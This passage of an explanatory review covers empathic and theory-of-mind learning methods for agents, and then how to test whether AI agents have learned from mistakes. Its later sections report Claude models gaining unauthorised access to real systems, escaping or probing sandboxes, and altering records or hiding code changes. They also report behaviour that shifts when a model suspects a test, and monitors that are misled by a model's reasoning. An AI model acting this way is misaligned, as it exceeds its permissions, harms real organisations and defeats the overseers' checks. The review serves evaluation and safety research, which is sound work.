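An agent can also forget a harm it once suffered, as the networks in Lipton and colleagues' study did, and may then fail to recognise the same danger to others. Mohamed and colleagues faced the same problem with rewards, since an agent that only cleans the river may forget what an apple is worth. They stored the agent's own rewarded and penalised steps and kept training the reward model on them.

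### Several others at once

Empathic DQN considers only one other agent, the closest. Bussmann and colleagues suggest averaging over everyone present, or using the value for whoever is worst off. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, worked out several such rules. Suppose an action changes the prospects of three bystanders by +10, +10 and −20:

- The average change is 0, so the agent is indifferent to the action.
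- If gains don't count, the average is −6.7, and one person's benefit can't make up for another's harm.
- If only the worst-off person counts, the result is −20.

The agent can also give each individual a different weight. However, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that it starts with a set of possible value functions for the others and the probability of each. Where the others resemble the agent, it could roughly estimate these functions by putting itself in their place.

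In Clean Up, the choice of rule made a large difference to the poorest agent. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded each agent according to its estimate of the others' average outcome, the five agents collected about 1,510 apples in total, but the poorest got none because one or two agents did nothing but clean. Agents that penalised inequality and looked ahead to future rewards collected about 1,350, and the poorest got about 250. Estimating everyone's outcome reasonably well therefore does not ensure that every agent gets something.

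Averaging also weakens the effect of each individual as a group grows. In a game where some agents must take a loss to pull a lever so that others can leave a room, one version of the method achieved the best possible result with two agents but nothing with twelve. Other versions achieved the best result at every group size tested.

### Others the agent cannot see

Both main methods need more information than a real robot would have. Empathic DQN's robot saw only a five-by-five area, but the software constructed the swapped state even when the cat was outside that area. The agent in the vat experiments could see the whole grid, including everyone's location. Bussmann and colleagues call the need to construct the swapped state onerous and suggest instead using software that detects other agents in camera images and a learned model of the world that can rearrange them.

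Mohamed and colleagues tested what happens when each agent sees only a limited window around itself. The agents still estimated each other's immediate rewards accurately, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between estimated and true rewards. But agents that penalised inequality and forecast future rewards collected no apples in Clean Up unless they had a memory. The forecasts caused this failure, since adding them to agents that knew everyone's true rewards also cut the harvest from 573 apples to none. An agent had not learned how much reward to expect from the parts of the map where the others stood, so it reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

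A second version of the method used similar forecasts only to decide how strongly to reinforce each action, and it collected about as many apples with a limited view as with a full one. Empathic DQN and the method of Tong and colleagues are closer to the version that failed, because they build long-term values for the other's position into the agent's objective. On this evidence, a robot with a limited view could judge fairly well whether somebody has just been hurt, but its estimate of how that person will fare later could be badly wrong.

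## Adding a model of what other agents see, do and want

Suppose a cleaning robot sees a delivery trolley rolling towards a person who can't see it behind a pillar. If the robot puts itself in the person's place but keeps its own knowledge of the trolley, it will expect the person to step aside, so it will do nothing. It could also misjudge someone who sees the trolley but is too rushed to stop, or someone who is waiting for the trolley and wants it to come close.

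A robot can learn from its own accidents what a collision does. To tell whether a person is about to collide with something, it also needs a model of that person, which is an estimate of what they see, will do and want.

### Beliefs that don't match the world

Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and to understand that other people's beliefs can differ from one's own. In the Sally-Anne test of false belief, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Most four-year-olds correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket, while most three-year-olds predict that she will look in the box, where they know the marble is.

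Children can use their own experience to work out what someone else knows. In an experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, some 18-month-olds tried on an opaque blindfold and others a transparent one that looked identical. They then watched a puppet remove a hidden object while an adult wore the same kind of blindfold. Only the infants who had worn the opaque one expected the adult to act as if the object were still there.

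A robot built by Zeng and colleagues learned from its own experience that objects continue to exist when it can't see them, and that a blindfold blocks its view. It then used both lessons to infer what another robot believed, and passed two false-belief tests adapted from infant studies.

### A bystander that predicts other agents' accidents

*A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to preventing accidents. Its simulated world is a 7 by 7 grid where a bystander and two pedestrians each walk to a goal, and randomly placed walls can hide the pedestrians from each other.

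The bystander runs a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons build up charge and fire in pulses, somewhat like biological ones. It makes its decision in five steps:

1. **Infer what the pedestrian sees.** This module suppresses the bystander's own view and estimates the pedestrian's, leaving out whatever a wall hides. Its connections are fixed.
2. **Infer the pedestrian's style.** From recent movements, the next module classifies the pedestrian as reckless, experienced or cautious. Reckless pedestrians consider only their goal, experienced ones avoid anyone they can see, and cautious ones also keep away from walls.
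3. **Predict the next action.** The network combines the estimated view with the style and chooses among five actions: up, down, left, right or stay.
4. **Judge the result.** Another module classifies the pedestrian's predicted position as safe or unsafe. During training, collisions activated the neurons that represent danger, so this is where the bystander applies its own experience.
5. **Intervene or carry on.** If the position is unsafe, the bystander stops the pedestrian from moving. Otherwise it continues towards its own goal.

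The style and action modules learn by a rule that combines timing with reward:

change in a connection = e × r

Here e measures how close together in time two neurons fired, and r is the reward. For the action module, r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. The rescue is a fixed response, so the bystander learns to recognise danger but not how to help.

The bystander has to consider both what the pedestrian can see and how cautiously it moves. An experienced pedestrian would avoid a collision it could see coming, so a bystander that ignored the wall blocking the pedestrian's view would see no need to help. A cautious pedestrian will probably move away from the wall anyway, so the bystander doesn't need to step in.

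Zhao and colleagues ran 100 random trials with each style of pedestrian. They scored every agent as follows, with a minimum of 0:

score = 50 − 3 × (time steps taken) − 40 if it collided − 10 if it helped

A bystander that reaches its goal in four steps therefore scores 38, or 28 if it also helps. The table compares its average scores with those of the earlier model by Zeng and colleagues, which assumes that other agents behave as it does.

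| Style of the second pedestrian | Bystander's score, new model | Bystander's score, earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 35.93 | 36.00 |
| Experienced | 37.28 | 36.18 |
| Cautious | 37.76 | 36.26 |

With the new model, the bystander lost fewer points when the pedestrian was cautious. If rescues account for the whole difference, the bystander rescued reckless pedestrians about 18 more times per 100 trials than cautious ones. With the earlier model, it scored almost the same with all three types of pedestrian.

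These scores measure the bystander's own losses, not the pedestrians' safety, and a bystander that never helped anyone would avoid the 10-point penalty. Zhao and colleagues show the reduction in risk only in histograms, where collisions clearly fell for reckless and experienced pedestrians but hardly changed for cautious ones. The comparison with the earlier model doesn't include the pedestrians' collisions, so we can't tell whether the new model only made fewer unnecessary rescues or also missed some necessary ones. Each trial also contained only one risk at a time.

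### Learning about beliefs from self-observation

Training data about beliefs is hard to collect because an observer can record what another agent does but not what it believes. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2022), the agent uses its own beliefs as training data instead. While it searches for a target, it records its actions together with its current estimate of the target's location. A second network learns from these records to interpret the behaviour of others.

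The simulated tests used 11 by 11 grids, each containing a target and three identical-looking distractors. The searching agent could see only the 5 by 5 area around it. One version of the observing network learned to predict the agent's target and next move, while another also learned to predict the agent's beliefs. The table shows how often each version identified the target correctly.

| Test | Training maps | Without beliefs | With beliefs |
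|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 5 | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| All cases | 25 | 67.6% | 69.5% |
| Target still out of the agent's sight | 15 | 51.1% | 58.2% |
| Target still out of the agent's sight | 300 | 63.1% | 61.6% |
| Agent that plans much less thoroughly | 25 | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| Agent that plans much less thoroughly | 120 | 68.6% | 68.5% |

Learning about beliefs helped most when the agent was still looking for its target and the observer had a moderate amount of data. Bianco and Ognibene conclude that the benefit carries over to agents that make decisions differently, but it shrank when the observed agent was much less capable than the observer. A robot that learned from its own efficient searches might therefore gain little insight into a confused person. The experiment tested only the observer's predictions, not whether it could use them to keep anyone safe.

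### Inferring what another agent wants

The bystander in Zhao and colleagues' grid can assume that nobody wants a collision. When agents have different goals, they may disagree about which outcomes are good. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have an agent infer another's rewards from its behaviour and combine them with its own:

sympathetic reward = β × own reward + (1 − β) × inferred reward

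To infer the rewards, a network first learns to predict the other agent's actions. Its outputs serve as estimates of the other's Q values, and subtracting the discounted value of what follows gives the reward:

inferred reward = Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)

For example, if an action is worth 10 to the other agent, the best next action is worth 5 and γ is 0.9, the inferred reward is 10 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

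Empathic DQN uses a fixed selfishness weight, but here β changes with the situation. It rises when an action would leave the other agent much better off than the learner and falls when the other would be much worse off. This keeps the learner from sacrificing itself to an agent that wants to harm it. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses exploitation by having agents adjust their gifts to others according to the relationships they infer.

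Senadeera and colleagues tested the sympathetic reward in the video game Pac-Man. The learner controlled Pac-Man, who earned 50 points for harming a ghost and lost 500 if the ghost killed him. On the smallest map, the method inferred a reward of −290 for the ghost when Pac-Man harmed it, and β was 0.27 for that event. The sympathetic reward for harming the ghost was therefore about:

0.27 × 50 + 0.73 × (−290) = −198

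The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that always avoiding the ghost may be a simpler policy to learn.

β averaged 0.86 when the ghost killed Pac-Man. This protects Pac-Man, as intended. But with the settings used, β should not exceed about 0.73 if the agent predicts the next state accurately, so the agent's predictions were probably poor around its own death.

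The inferred rewards were also unreliable. On the same map, an ordinary step had an inferred reward of −257 for the ghost, almost as bad as being harmed. In another game, the learner could open a door for an agent that needed to reach its pellets. When that agent was locked in, the inferred reward for opening the door was 10.8. When only one of its pellets was behind the door, opening it still helped, but the inferred reward was −2.3 because the benefit came later and the method failed to credit it to opening the door.

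### Using the agent's own values as a scale

Behaviour alone doesn't determine the size of someone's rewards. If we multiplied all of an agent's rewards by ten, its best actions would stay the same. EMOTE, which imagines another's liquorice as the agent's own chocolate, addresses this by having the learner's own value network evaluate the imagined state, which puts both agents' rewards on one scale. The network that does the imagining learns by minimising:

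(1 − δ) × (mismatch with the other's action) + δ × (change to the state)

The second term preserves things that both agents treat alike, such as walls. If its weight δ is too high, the learner assumes that the other agent shares its goals.

In the published version of their study, Senadeera and colleagues compared EMOTE with the 2022 method in four games. In the two assistive games, the learner could open a door for the other agent at a small loss to itself. In the two adversarial games, the agents could harm each other, and the learner earned points for doing so. One version of EMOTE altered each object separately, and the other altered the whole picture. The hand-coded version swapped the agents' pellets, as the designers had specified.

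| Game and outcome | Selfish | 2022 method | EMOTE, by object / whole picture | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1, door opened | 44% | 99% | 99% / 83% | 100% |
| Assistive 2, door opened | 9% | 17% | 40% / 38% | 19% |
| Adversarial 1, other agent harmed | 50% | 45% | 24% / 17% | 10% |
| Adversarial 1, learner won | 46% | 26% | 40% / 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial 2, other agent harmed | 29% | 12% | 10% / 12% | 3% |
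| Adversarial 2, learner won | 73% | 31% | 44% / 47% | 33% |

The reported uncertainties reach 15 percentage points, so some of these differences could be due to chance. EMOTE's clearest advantage over the 2022 method was in the first adversarial game, where it harmed the other agent about half as often. But it still harmed that agent roughly a fifth of the time, and in the second adversarial game both methods won far less often than a selfish agent. The hand-coded version caused the least harm, which suggests that designers who already know what the other agent values should specify it directly.

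In a separate game, two other agents each collected their own pellets. EMOTE made the learner take fewer of those agents' pellets, but an existing method of inferring rewards did about as well.

EMOTE can represent another agent's wants only in terms of things the learner values. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a crude picture of an agent with more complex goals, and that EMOTE may fail if the two agents have little in common. For example, a learner that only collects objects has no goal comparable to another agent's wish to explore.

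False beliefs can also mislead any method that infers what people want from their behaviour. If a person walks into the path of a trolley hidden from them by a pillar, a robot that assumes they can see the trolley might conclude that they want to be hit. EMOTE avoids part of this problem because it receives the state as the other agent sees it, but a real robot would have to infer that view first.

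### How much an agent must know about others

The simplest case is an agent that already knows what everyone wants. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes two vehicles approaching a bottleneck. Waiting would lower the slower vehicle's utility by 0.1 and the faster one's by 0.2, so the slower one should give way. This calculation is easy because each vehicle knows how much every outcome is worth to the other.

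The 2022 method and EMOTE don't need those figures, but they need many records of the other agent's states, actions and next states. They also assume the other agent follows a fixed policy. Robots that work together could share such records, but a robot has none for a passer-by it meets for the first time.

The bystander in Zhao and colleagues' experiment can judge a new pedestrian from a few movements. But it needed training examples labelled with each pedestrian's true style and next action, and it can recognise only three styles. A usually careful pedestrian who is looking at a phone might not fit any of them.

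### Learning from other agents' mistakes

An agent can also learn about dangers to itself by watching others. Robots that share a table of mistakes can learn from each other if each one records exactly which action caused the harm, but an agent watching a stranger may see only where the stranger goes.

Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this situation. A "demonstrator" behaves dangerously, for instance by walking into lava, and the learner tries to complete its own task while visiting different places:

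objective = expected reward + β × D

Here β is a fixed weight, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the learner's distribution of visited places differs from the demonstrator's. If the learner spends 50% of its time in a place where the demonstrator spends 5%, that place adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 1.15 to D.

In six grid worlds, Venuto and colleagues measured how long the learner took to succeed 85% of the time. On one map, the method cut this from 972,000 frames to 304,000. On two maps where the learner had to cross lava, it cut the time by only 3% to 5%. On another, the simpler of its two versions took 36% longer than ordinary reinforcement learning. In some worlds, the trained learner also stayed one square farther from the lava.

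A related method for agents with a limited view gave much larger gains in a 3D world where the demonstrator walked in the road. Venuto and colleagues urge caution about this result because the road filled one whole side of the world, so avoiding it left the learner a small area to search for its goal.

The method treats everything the demonstrator did as a possible mistake, so if the demonstrator walked down a safe corridor before stepping into lava, the learner has a reason to avoid the corridor too. Venuto and colleagues had to adjust β so that the learner could follow part of the demonstrator's route, and they found that the method worked best when the lava was in a separate area. Somebody must also tell the learner that the demonstrator is a bad example.

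### Why agents seldom learn by watching

*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary reinforcement-learning agents usually don't learn from the experts around them. Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, multiply each adjustment to the policy by the reward that followed. If a novice watches an expert pick up a key and open a door but earns no reward itself in that attempt, the adjustment is zero and the novice learns nothing from what it saw.

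Ndousse and colleagues designed the training so that agents could benefit from watching each other. Agents had to visit three identical-looking tiles in a hidden order, earning 1 for a correct tile and losing 1.5 for a wrong one. Each agent's colour changed from red to blue as it earned rewards, so a novice could see who was doing well. The novice also learned to predict what it would see next, so it could learn from an expert's actions even when it earned no reward.

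Novices without the prediction task stopped after one tile, even with experts present, and so did agents that had the task but trained alone. Most novices that had the task and trained with experts outperformed the experts. They waited while an expert found the correct order by trial and error, then followed that order. When the experimenters removed the penalty for wrong tiles, agents did not learn to rely on others.

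This strategy lets an agent benefit from failures without having any of its own, but the expert suffers the consequences. That does no harm when the expert only loses a few points in a game. If the danger were real, a robot that had learned this strategy might let a person cross a possibly unsafe floor first, and its reward would not encourage it to warn them.

Novices that always trained with experts also became dependent on them. After about 500,000 episodes, one novice began to perform worse on its own, because it no longer explored when it had nobody to follow. Switching to 75% solo training and 25% training with experts prevented this. The novice then did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

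### Tests with language models

Language models can often answer questions about false beliefs, but researchers disagree about what this ability consists of. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of an open model with 14 billion parameters. One group of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked mismatches between a representation and the current state of the world. Another group retrieved the answer. This mechanism isn't specific to minds, since an outdated photograph can also fail to match the world. The study doesn't rule out additional mechanisms for beliefs.

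An agent may also have to act on what it knows about someone's beliefs. For example, a coding agent might need to warn a colleague who wrongly thinks a folder is backed up. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses the term "planning theory of mind" for the ability to plan actions that change other people's mental states. As its title indicates, a model can persuade people without this ability, so success at persuasion is weak evidence that a model understands what people believe.

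*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether agents could create beliefs without conversation. The agents sent characters to different rooms in a simulated building to control what each one saw. Recent models completed many of the tasks. They did worse when they had to create a false belief, manage more beliefs, or manage beliefs about other beliefs.

The paper also warns that an agent could use this ability to do harm. For instance, it could frame another agent for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find. None of these three studies tested whether a model would use its understanding of beliefs to protect someone.

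### What each method takes from the agent and infers about others

| Method | Taken from the agent itself | Inferred about the other | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping places, as in Empathic DQN | Its own values | Nothing beyond the other's position | Assumes that the other knows and wants the same things |
| Spiking-network bystander | Its experience of collisions | View, style and next action | Misses a rescue, or helps needlessly, if it misjudges the style |
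| Self-observation | Its own beliefs and the actions that followed | Beliefs and target | Misreads agents that search less efficiently |
| Sympathetic reward of 2022 | Its own rewards and prospects | A reward for each kind of event | Gets the size of rewards wrong and overlooks delayed benefits |
| EMOTE | Its own values, used as a scale | Which things matter to the other as the agent's own things matter to it | Can't represent a want unlike any of its own |
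| Avoiding a dangerous demonstrator | The reward for its own task | Where the demonstrator tends to go | Avoids safe places that the demonstrator also visited |
| Following experts | Its own rewards and its predictions of what it will see | Whose behaviour is worth following | Depends on experts and lets them take the risks |

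## Testing whether the lesson has been learned

A cleaning robot that hasn't put a mop in an outlet for a month may have learned not to, or it may not have been near an outlet. To find out, developers have to place it beside an outlet with a wet mop, somewhere the mistake would do no damage, and see what it does. They also need to test whether it recognises similar dangers, whether it can still do harmless work near an outlet, and whether it still avoids the mistake after further training.

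### Four tests, in order

| Test | Example | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The same mistake | The robot holds a wet mop beside the outlet | The agent never learned the lesson, can't retrieve it or doesn't act on it |
| The same kind of mistake in a new setting | The robot carries a bucket of water past a plugged-in heater | The lesson is too narrow |
| Harmless tasks that look similar | The robot has to dust beside the outlet with a dry cloth | The lesson is too broad |
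| All of the above after further training | The robot repeats the trials after learning to wash windows | Later training has weakened or distorted the lesson |

Running the tests in this order saves work, because if the robot repeats the exact mistake, there is little point in testing whether the lesson carries over to heaters. If it avoids both dangers, it may simply be refusing to work near anything electrical, and the dusting task would show whether it is.

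Developers can test whether an agent would repeat a mistake by restoring the situation just before it and letting the agent choose again many times, much as Shah did to find the cause of a failure. Anthropic (2026) did this with newer models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The table shows how often each model held back when it faced the same decision.

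| Incident replayed | Model that made the mistake | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 stopped in replays of the Mythos 5 incident but almost always went ahead in replays of another, so a developer who tested only the first would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The replays also covered only one turn and began with a different model's actions, so they don't show whether Opus 5 would have reached that point on its own.

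Anthropic tested for the same kind of mistake in new settings by giving models programming and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5's disregard for boundaries was therefore not confined to security exercises. New settings matter because training can improve a model's results on a test without fixing the behaviour, as *Teaching Claude Why* found with blackmail. After progress on those blackmail tests, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog looked at other situations and described agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

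Harmless tasks are easy to leave out of testing, and Mythos 5 shows what can go wrong. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that this practice made the model lazy. The other version skipped the practice and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that the practice was not particularly responsible for the laziness, and that removing it probably helped to make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. Testing on harmless tasks that resembled the impossible ones might have settled whether the practice caused the laziness before the model was released.

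The same episode shows why a retest needs enough trials. In Anthropic's safety tests, the released version did slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Suppose further training raises an agent's failure rate from 2% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about 1,100 trials before the training and as many after it.

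### How much a clean record shows

Let p be the chance that an agent fails in one trial. If trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on an agent's failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. So 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, but no stronger claim at that confidence level. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty. If it then met 10,000 such situations a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

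To show that the failure rate is under 0.1%, developers need 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would need 470 trials instead of 300 to support "under 1%". If they change the agent in response to the failure, they have to start counting again, preferably with new scenarios. Developers can establish such a bound without the agent failing, but they still have to run the trials where the failure budget allows for a failure.

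Trials are rarely independent. In one of its tests, Anthropic ran 12 scenarios five times each, for 60 runs per model. Had all 60 been clean and independent, the bound would have been about 5%. But if a model that passes a scenario once always passes it, the repeats add nothing, and 12 clean trials support only "under 22%". (For so few trials, the 3/n shortcut gives a slightly high 25%.) For cases in between, a common approximation is:

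effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between those runs, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. With ρ = 0.5, the 60 runs provide as much information as 20 independent runs, and the bound is about 15%.

A clean record also depends on how many failures the checker catches. If the checker catches only half, 300 apparently clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is under 2%. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents the company eventually found. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during that model's incident. When the experimenters removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning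 had led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated and the actions as harming nobody.

Finally, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model went on to engage with the real company's system in about 69% of runs. This fell to 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited it. A developer who tested only with the operator's prohibition would have seen no failures and would not have learned how the model behaved without it.

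### The fall in sandbox misuse

Anthropic now runs a test called Siren on new models before release. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help the model finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that the test used 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency or asked the model to search for something, but they never authorised it to leave the sandbox. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounded the weak one.

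Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If each model faced all 1,700 scenarios, then even with a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same kind of sandbox, the test would be equivalent to about 230 independent trials, which is more than enough to rule out chance as the explanation for so large a difference.

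In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) described the result as a lower tendency to escape, but how large the problem is depends on what counts as an escape. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

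Mythos 5.1 was the model that never tried to leave its sandbox in the earlier programming and data tasks, so its figure here shows the risk of relying on a clean record. Anthropic also reported that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a sandbox weakness to read files outside its environment, an incident the company rated low in severity.

Anthropic has not fully established what caused the fall from 39% to 3.1%, according to 杨. The company thinks that teaching models to respect boundaries, through supervised examples and reinforcement learning, may have helped, but that other factors remain unclear. It does not credit training on records of past escapes, so the fall is not evidence that Claude learned from its own incidents.

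There is better evidence for a related effect. In September, Anthropic reported an experiment that took Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of tasks about appropriate boundaries. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Because both versions came from the same starting point, this comparison is much stronger evidence about the effect of training than one between different generations of models.

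Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command, unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each zero came from 1,700 independent scenarios, the true rate would be below about 0.2%, but with the correlation assumed above it could be as high as 1.3%. The model may also lack these protections when someone else deploys it with different instructions.

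### When a model suspects it is being tested

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a report from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose such a model completes 300 trials without a failure and suspects a test in 96% of them. If it always behaves well when suspicious, only the other 12 trials show what it does when it thinks the situation is real. Those 12 support only the claim that its failure rate in such situations is under 22%, not under 1%. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it normally would. But adding more trials of the same kind hardly helps, because the model will suspect a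 test in most of those too.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses how Anthropic measured this, using tools that read a model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and the UK institute also disagree about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in their tests.

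Knowing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of its security incidents where the task could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that the surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Because this was true, the test may overstate what these models would do to real people.

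The real incidents suggest this is a poor excuse. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behavior changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

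Similarly, in the UK institute's own testing, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate of 21% is well below the 82% in Anthropic's simulation, but the two studies counted different actions, and Anthropic's used an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's incident in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes that it is in a simulation.

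Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one but expects other gaps remain.

### METR's review of the evidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

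They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be hard to find.

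METR's review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review came out before Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't cover the November sandbox results. An argument based on limited capabilities also becomes weaker as models become more capable.
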